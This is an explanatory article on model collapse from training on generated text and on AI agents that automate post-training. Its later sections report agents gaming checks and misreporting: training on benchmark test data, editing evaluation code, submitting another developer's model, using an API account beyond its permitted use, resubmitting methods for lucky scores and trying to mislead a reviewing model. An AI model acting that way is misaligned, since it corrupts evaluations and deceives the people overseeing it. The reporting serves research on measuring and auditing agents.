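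The *Nature* experiment also used the generated text without checking it. *The Curse of Recursion* had attributed irreversible defects to the "use of model-generated content", and the published paper narrowed this to "indiscriminate use". Selecting generated text helps only if it adds information that the generator lacks or removes its errors. Comparing solutions with known answers, as DeepSeek did, can do that, but a filter that favors conventional sentences can speed up the loss of variety.

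## Whether real data prevents collapse, and how much web text is machine-written

Web pages written before ChatGPT are still in public archives, and new text joins them instead of replacing them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the same sequences of models in two ways. Under "replace", each model trained only on its predecessor's output. Under "accumulate", each model trained on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

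### The same models under both regimes

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size for the next generation. The table gives the loss on held-out stories from the original set:

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
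| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When each generation's data replaced the earlier data, the smallest model's loss was 2.91 by the tenth generation, a perplexity of 18, up from 6. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours typical text, raised the loss to 9.85. When data accumulated instead, the low temperature did no harm over four generations.

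Models in the accumulate regime also see more data, so the team tried a third regime in which each model trained on a growing set written entirely by its predecessor. The smallest model's loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, lower than 2.39 but still higher than at the start, so the larger amount of text does not explain the difference.

When data accumulated, later models also trained for longer, so their falling losses do not show that the generated stories were useful. In a version of the experiment with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original set gave a loss of 2.56, and one pass over that set plus three generated sets gave 2.28. Three passes over the original set alone gave 1.99.

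TinyStories is an odd choice of "real" data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. It also has a small vocabulary and few rare facts to lose. Photographs of faces were a harder test. The error kept rising even when each model's output was added to the existing data, though much more slowly than when the output replaced that data, and the later models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

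### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The argument is easiest to follow when the model is a single number, estimated by averaging T noisy measurements.

The first model misses the true value by a random error e₁. It then generates T new measurements around its own estimate, and their average misses that estimate by a new error e₂. Under replace, the second model copies this average, so its total error is e₁ + e₂. Under accumulate, it averages the original measurements, which are off by e₁, with the new ones, which are off by e₁ + e₂. Its error is therefore e₁ + e₂/2. Continuing in this way gives

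replace: error = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₙ

accumulate: error = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up. If V is the first model's expected squared error, then after n generations

replace: V × n

accumulate: V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below V × π²/6, or about 1.64 V

In the full regression, V is σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of data points each generation adds. The third regime, with growing sets from the latest model only, gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit:

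| Generation | Replace | Growing sets from the latest model | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Statisticians knew part of this before anyone spoke of model collapse. Dey and Donoho, in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), cite an earlier finding that if a model is fitted to real data, an estimate from its synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data. This is the factor of 2 in the second row.

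By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has hardly grown since the tenth. The original data still has an influence because every later dataset is centred on an estimate that the original data helped determine. But the first error, e₁, never shrinks, because no new real data is added.

### A growing pool and a fixed training budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. One was the chain of bell curves. With accumulated data and n samples per generation, the expected variance settles at

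original variance × sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

This is 98.4% of the original variance for 100 samples and 84% for 10. With 100 samples, the expected squared error of the mean rises from 1% of the original variance and settles at 1.6%, an increase by a factor that is again close to π²/6.

Another experiment fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 human-rated answers to instructions. All three got worse over ten generations under replace but stayed stable under accumulate. These models are much larger than the ones in the *Nature* experiment.

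Training on everything takes more compute in each generation, so Kazdan and colleagues added a middle case. All the data stays in the pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of that sample is original. In the five settings they tried, including TinyStories, the loss rose faster than under accumulate and more slowly than under replace, and it usually levelled off. When Kazdan and several of the same researchers reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had proved that it must level off.

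The middle case is the closest of the three to what happens when a developer samples from a growing web. It is less reassuring about rare items than about averages, because if the original data mentions something once, the tenth model has only a one in ten chance of being trained on that mention.

Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on different mixtures of real answers and answers generated by an earlier fine-tuned copy. Adding about 1,000 generated examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but adding generated examples to larger real sets nearly always raised it. In some cases, a purely real set beat a mixed set containing ten times as many real examples. These results are for generated answers that nobody had filtered for quality. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a simple statistical model of language to reach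 a similar conclusion, that the amount of synthetic text needs to be chosen carefully even when real data is in the mixture.

### How little real data can stop complete collapse

In very simple models, a single real value per generation can be enough. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 99 values from the previous model and one new value from the real distribution, whose variance is σ². Let v be the model's expected variance and b the expected squared error of its mean. Maximum likelihood then gives

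new v = (99² × v + 99 × (b + σ²)) ÷ 100²

new b = (99² × b + 99 × v + σ²) ÷ 100²

These settle at v = 0.66σ² and b = 0.34σ². The variance no longer vanishes, but it falls by about a third, and the mean wanders. The real value must be new in each generation. If the same one were reused, the models would slowly narrow around it.

A bell curve is defined by only two numbers, and every real value carries information about both. A language model has billions of parameters and must learn millions of separate facts, and a page about one town doesn't help correct errors about another. In the example of the 100 birds, one real sighting per generation would bring back the lost kingfisher about once in 100 generations. So even if a simple model is guaranteed never to collapse completely, a language model may still lose facts it had learned.

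### The opposing result: strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also used linear regression in *Strong Model Collapse*, but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They claim that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when it makes up only 1% of that set.

In their set-up, real labels follow one rule and synthetic labels follow a slightly different one. A model that fits both ends up with a blend. If a share p of the data is synthetic, the blend misses the true rule by p times the gap between the two rules, and for a large training set the error is approximately

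error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where n is the total number of examples, d is the number of inputs and c² measures the squared gap. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
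| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Progress does stop, as Dohmatob and colleagues say, but the error at which it stops is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. With 1% synthetic data, that error is one that would take a million real examples to reach in this case. With 10%, it is a hundred times higher. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers this limit, but only a weight of zero removes it.

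The result depends heavily on the assumption that the gap between synthetic and real data stays the same however much data there is. This fits old pages written by a weak model, which stay online with their mistakes. It fits less well if the generator also learns from the growing stock of real data, because the gap then shrinks. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, human forum posts are synthetic data for a model tested on encyclopedia articles, yet developers get good results from mixing such sources. A linear model also has to average two conflicting rules, whereas a language model may learn that different kinds of text follow different patterns.

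Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on a set of simple stories like TinyStories. Adding generated stories made the models improve more slowly as the dataset grew. The researchers expect improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment does not show this. When they trained on generated stories alone, deeper models had lower loss than shallower ones on up to about 10 billion tokens but higher loss beyond about 30 billion, so using a larger model doesn't always reduce the harm from generated data.

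Kang and colleagues argue that their results with rephrased pages limit how far the 1% claim applies to a single round of pre-training. But their generator had learned from far more text than the student model had. The generator in the GPT-2 experiment had learned only from the same stories as its student, so it could not add new information.

### Eight definitions of collapse

The two teams' regression results are compatible. When data accumulates, the tenth model has ten times as much data as the first. Its error is 1.55 V, about 15 times the roughly 0.1 V it would have if all that data were real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error has a ceiling, but by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard it is collapse because more data no longer helps.

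In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse, several of them unstated. Four can be checked against the simple models above:

| What counts as collapse | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variance shrinks to zero | Yes | No |
| Error is higher than with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
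| More data helps less than real data would | Yes | Yes |

The other four are a catastrophic rise in error (for which papers often give no threshold), the loss or merging of whole categories, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of content that the real data would never contain.

In their face experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues added generated images to a fixed set of photographs. A standard measure of the distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

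A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of rare cases and the merging of categories, but they prove that the distance between the fitted and original bell curves grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this unbounded growth comes entirely from the drifting mean, since the shrinking variance adds only a bounded amount.

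*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of collapse should state what happens with near certainty in a single training run, rather than on average across many, because a developer gets only one training history. *Context Collapse* (2026) makes a similar case.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error in models trained on accumulating web data will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect the models to lose some rare cases and categories, though they don't know how many or how fast, and they warn that minority groups may bear much of the harm. Several of them also wrote the accumulation papers, so this is not a neutral review. They acknowledge the main gap in their evidence: the accumulation results concern average loss, and nobody had connected accumulation to the survival of rare cases.

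### Filters and what the verifier knows

Developers rarely train on model output without checking it first. DeepSeek, for example, kept only solutions with correct answers. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such checks over many rounds of training.

Their verifier, which may be a person or another model, has its own idea of the right answer and accepts or rejects each generated example. In their regression model it accepts an example when

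|y − prediction of the verifier's centre| ≤ r × size of the input + an allowance for noise

The centre is the verifier's best estimate of the true rule, and r sets how strict the verifier is. The model being trained has no access to the centre or r and learns only from the examples the verifier accepts.

In an example with one number, the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 13 and the verifier's centre is 11. The model generates values around 13. The verifier accepts more of those near 11, so the accepted values average less than 13 and the next model's estimate is lower. If each round closes 30% of the gap, the estimates run 13, 12.4, 11.98 and continue towards 11. The error falls from 3 towards 1, but no further. If the first estimate had been 10.5, the same verifier would have raised the error from 0.5 towards 1.

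Yi and colleagues prove that this happens in general, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model converges to the verifier's centre, and a stricter verifier only speeds this up. A slightly biased verifier can help in the short term, because discarding outlying examples reduces random error by more than the bias adds, but after many rounds only the bias remains.

One test of the theory used an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the best 10% of the generated images. After 40 rounds, the model's distance from real images was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000, while the version without a filter had degraded badly. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or got worse. The improvement therefore came from real data, because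 the verifier passed on part of what it had learned from the 60,000 digits. The verifier also tended to reject the kinds of digit that the model drew poorly, which reduced the variety of the images.

In a test on news summaries, a 135-million-parameter language model improved over several rounds and then levelled off. The verifier had chosen the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, so here too the filter brought in information from human text. Without a filter, the scores fluctuated around their starting point for 15 rounds.

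Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single correct answer. This suits mathematics, where a verifier that compares final answers has very little bias. For essays, there may be no single "true" model to recover. If the verifier is a language-model judge that favours length or its own style, repeated filtering will move the trained model towards those preferences, much as reinforcement learning does.

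### Signs of AI authorship on the web

How much this matters for pre-training depends partly on how much machine-written text developers collect. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). The study counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher as showing signs of AI authorship, so the count includes pages that a person wrote and an AI model substantially edited.

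In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed such signs. In the early 2026 snapshots, the share was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms, so the figures for .edu and .gov are barely distinguishable from zero. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most of those were pages both classified as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, these two figures would imply that each flagged only about 63% of the pages the other did. The overall shares of flagged pages were still close, because the disagreements largely cancelled out.

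The growing use of em dashes is a sign of more machine-written text that can be measured without an AI detector. On dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Changes in people's own writing habits may explain part of the increase, but it fits the other evidence.

### What the 35% figure covers

A snapshot contains many pages too old to have been written by a chatbot. Among pages in the July 2026 sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, so this figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random selection. Sites that add dates automatically, such as news sites and company blogs, may use AI more or less than others.

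The 10% figure gives a rough check. If 35% of all newer pages had signs of AI authorship and 1% of older ones were false alarms, a total of 10% would mean that about a quarter of the snapshot dates from after ChatGPT's release:

0.35 × 0.26 + 0.01 × 0.74 ≈ 0.10

If newer pages make up half of the snapshot, the share among them would be about 19%, so 35% is not a reliable estimate for all recent web pages.

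Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, got the same number with a different method. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each page so that they didn't need a date in its code. They ran a Pangram detector on the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

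The match supports the rough size of the figure, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because both used detectors from one company, which may make the same mistakes. They also measured different things. Dolezal and colleagues looked at what was new in each month up to mid-2025, while Pew looked at everything dated since late 2022 and still online in mid-2026.

### Which feared effects appeared

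Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text by checking whether each effect grew in the months with more of it:

| Feared effect | Correlation with AI text | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | 0.56 | Yes |
| More false statements | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to sources | −0.12 | No |
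| More padding | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles become more alike | 0.24 | No |

Direct comparisons gave results in the same direction for the first two. AI sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high.

The four negative results don't rule out a real but modest change in style, which could easily have gone undetected because a correlation across 33 monthly values has to exceed roughly 0.34 to count as significant. The positive results are also limited, because AI text increased steadily over the period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily. In the accompanying survey, 83% of US adults thought that individual writing styles were disappearing.

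The finding about similar meanings is the most relevant to model collapse, because one definition of collapse is a loss of variety. However, the finding describes the web text, not any model trained on it.

### Whether deployed models have degraded

None of these studies identifies a deployed model that machine-written web text has made worse. The models that declined were research models, in chains that researchers built for their experiments. Dolezal and colleagues say that the 35% figure turns model collapse into "an empirical concern", but they did not train a model to test for it.

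Such an effect would be hard to see from outside. Developers change their architecture, data and post-training between releases, and better methods could hide the harm from worse data. The share of AI pages in a training corpus can also differ from their share in a crawl, because developers remove most pages before training, as the Olmo team did. A filter that selects for tidy explanatory prose may keep a higher proportion of AI pages than of human ones. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on equal amounts of text from before and after 2022, filtered in the same way, and measure how well each version handles rare facts and dialects, as well as its average loss.

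Developers can still use older text, since Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. For subjects that text covers, they are much closer to adding synthetic data to real data than to replacing real data with it. But a model has to learn about recent events from recent pages, where machine-written text is most common and there is no older human record to correct it.

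## Agents that run post-training from start to finish

Autoresearch and LLMZero improve a training run that people have already set up. Turning a base model into an assistant also requires finding training data, deciding whether a model should write some of it, and choosing between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do all of this on their own.

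### The PostTrainBench task

The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, a script that scores the model on that benchmark, and one H100 GPU for ten hours. It can search the web and download data, but it gets no starter code, training examples or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. Its instructions forbid training on the test data, changing the evaluation script, or fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied.

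Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks. The benchmarks were AIME 2025, GPQA, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, an easy subset of HealthBench, GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short Python programs) and BFCL, which tests function calling. In function calling, the model reads a request and the description of a software function and must write a correct call with the right values.

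For the overall score, they gave each benchmark a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

and scaled the weights to add up to 1. The official model is the instruction-tuned version that the base model's developer released. On BFCL the official models average 85.0% and the base models 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On AIME the gap is only 27.5 points, so one point on AIME counts three times as much. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score.

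### A run from 0% to 37.3%

Rank and colleagues published a shortened log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model, for HumanEval. The agent first checked the time limit and tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems.

The agent searched the web for programming exercises with solutions and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. To avoid contamination, the script dropped any exercise containing one of more than 70 HumanEval functions. The first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the steps done. At that pace the full run would have taken 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out from the first few minutes.

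With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained on them for one pass. The evaluation script then crashed because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a configuration file for them, downloaded the file and tested again. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. In the remaining time, the agent trained on 30,000 examples for two passes and reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

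None of these steps needed a new idea, but together they are fairly representative of an engineer's working day. The agent recovered from two failures without help, and its worst mistake was in planning.

### What the scores measure

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, an average over three runs of each task:

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models prompted with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
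|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench, easy | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Arena-Hard, writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the base models' score and closed 36% of the gap to the official models. Over a third of its gain came from function calling. Another quarter came from GPQA, where the base models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to answer in the required format. After training, they scored about 25%.

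The third column shows how much of the improvement comes from format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no training, the base models reached 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling. The other six benchmarks contribute 17.5 points to its weighted average and 18.0 to that of the prompted models. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted models didn't have to use the chat format that the evaluation script requires for trained ones. Format also doesn't explain the improvement for every model. Gemma-3-4B solved only 0.5% of HumanEval with examples in the prompt, so the training in the published run did something that examples could not.

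Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going much further would probably take distillation from a stronger model, reinforcement learning or new methods.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit, some after two or three hours.

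### Beating the official model at function calling

In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official release.

Google's model had to converse, reason, write code and refuse harmful requests in many languages, while the agent's model only had to write function calls, and the test uses only one simple category of them. Nobody measured what the agent's model had lost in other areas. The result shows that a developer who needs a small model for one narrow, well-measured job might get it from an agent in a day. It doesn't show that the agent could have produced Google's model, and the 51.1% average suggests that it could not.

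There is also reason to be cautious about GPT-5.1 Codex Max, because in the ten-hour runs it trained on BFCL's test questions for three of the four base models. The public copy of BFCL stores those questions under the label "train". Rank and colleagues don't say which three models were affected. They replace the score of a run that breaks the rules with the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check.

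The paper also reports that a Gemma model post-trained by an agent beat the official version on GPQA, 33% to 31%. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### The methods agents chose

The agents could use any training method, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. They always did so after a round of fine-tuning and used a simple check of the final answer as the reward, much as in DeepSeek-R1. One agent tried DPO once. Agents rewrote the same training script several times with different data and settings instead of changing the method.

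This may be a sensible choice, because ten hours on one GPU is very little time for reinforcement learning, especially with a small model that rarely answers correctly.

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft Research, tests agents on reinforcement learning, which PostTrainBench agents mostly avoided. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks use fixed data and a rule-based reward. In the hardest, the agent has to build a system in which the model acts in an environment and learns from records of its own attempts as training continues.

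On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, one agent raised the score of the model it was training from 5.97 to 93.28. It fine-tuned the model on examples and then used reinforcement learning on the model's new attempts at the tasks. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research with a search engine, the best gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise of the evaluation. Changing the language model that ran the agent, with the same surrounding software, raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

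Even here, supervised methods usually gave the best final result. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts did so on only one of the six tasks, ALFWorld. Agents can therefore build a system for this kind of reinforcement learning, at least sometimes, but within a fixed budget it seldom does better than supervised methods.

### How often agents broke the rules

In PostTrainBench, another agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and looked for violations. Rank and colleagues describe three kinds:

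| Violation | Cases reported |
|---|---|
| Training on test data | 23 flags across five agents in an extended audit, plus GPT-5.1 Codex Max's runs on BFCL |
| Submitting another model | One: Kimi K2.5 handed in the official Qwen3-1.7B after its own training had failed |
| Unauthorised synthetic data | One: GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI account that it was allowed to use only for evaluation |

Some of the agents flagged for using test data loaded the whole test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5, for example, repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times. Others copied individual questions into their scripts, wrote exercises to match the questions their model had failed, or used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test.

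Some violations look accidental. An agent could easily mistake a test set labelled "train" for training data. In the OpenAI account case, the agent noted the restriction about two and a half hours in, then broke it at about seven hours, after a series of failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think that by then the rule was no longer in the text the model could read. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent changed the evaluation code to raise its score.

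Opus 4.6, the top scorer, also had the most flags, in 12 of its 84 runs, eight of them involving HumanEval. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test, but the evidence for a general link is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules and scored around 10%. The checking agent can also miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules, and a contaminated public dataset is particularly hard to spot.

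The penalty is mild. An agent whose training has failed would get the base model's score anyway, so a flag costs it nothing.

### Scores since March 2026

The best agent scores 27.9% in the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, up from 23.2% in the March paper. The official models still score 51.1%.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tried to teach an open model to post-train other models, using rejection sampling and distillation. They built 281 training tasks, mostly from datasets in recent research papers, and had leading models post-train small models on them. They discarded sessions with cheating, recurring mistakes or no measurable improvement, which left 324. Fine-tuning an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%.

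In the same tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%. Gao and colleagues used a slower GPU than the official benchmark, but they gave the agents guidance on the workflow and downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that earlier agents had found. Their figures are therefore not official scores, although GPT-5.5's official score is very close, at 27.2%. Agents had passed the level that Rank and colleagues expected to be easy, but the official models remained well ahead.

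### Agents that correct unwanted behaviour

A higher score on HumanEval makes a model more capable. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues asked whether agents can also make a model better behaved. In an earlier project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then set agents to work on ten common faults:

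| Fault | Behaviour the agents had to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request phrased to get round the model's training |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
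| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could change the training method and the data, but each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared a literature survey, a forum and a ranking of all results so far.

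Before each attempt, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a separate model compared the paper with the code. The separate model rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied answers from Claude or another leading model, or used a larger model to write training data. Most methods therefore trained the small model on its own output, selected or corrected by rules.

### How Chen and colleagues scored and tested the fixes

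The agents worked towards a combined score on three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, it starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The combined score is the geometric mean of the shares, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. Three shares of 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average but give only 0.36. If an agent makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fitting its method to one test. When the team had agents optimise a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to others.

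A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by MMLU, GSM8K and a test of following instructions. Damage counted as clear only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. This rule is lenient, because if each interval extended 3 points either way, a method could pass despite a loss of almost 6 points.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues then checked them in three ways:

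- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.
- The team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.
- They ran Petri, a tool in which a language model plays out a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation.

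The Petri result is the strongest of the three because the agents had not optimised for Petri and the team did not use it to choose which method to report. Success on Petri also suggests that the models had learned more than the format of multiple-choice safety tests.

After each run, language models searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, they imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, they tried to mislead the reviewing model. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three of its ranking. The rate isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 in 84, because the rules differed and a reviewer had to approve each method before it ran.

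### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The two sides did very different work, however. The researchers wrote down an idea for the team to implement and measure. They never saw a score and could not revise anything. The agents saw the result of each attempt and tried again, about 150 times per fault. Making so many attempts also inflates the best score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

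The apparent size of the agents' lead also depends on which humans they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, and Anthropic adds that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

A fairer test would give people the same feedback as the agents, or compare people's ideas with the agents' first attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, and propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. The cost makes this attractive. At $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours, though the agents also need GPUs.

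Human ideas did not help as starting points either. The team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. Both groups had the same survey of published research, so the agents still drew on human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

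In their most ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

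Anthropic describes the dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure calls for caution because in this case the agent optimised the Petri score, which had been an independent check in the main experiments. Anthropic's full training also has to address far more than ten faults, and the early version of Opus had already received some training on relevant data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

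The paper first appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the results better. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so an agent could tell within an hour whether a method worked.

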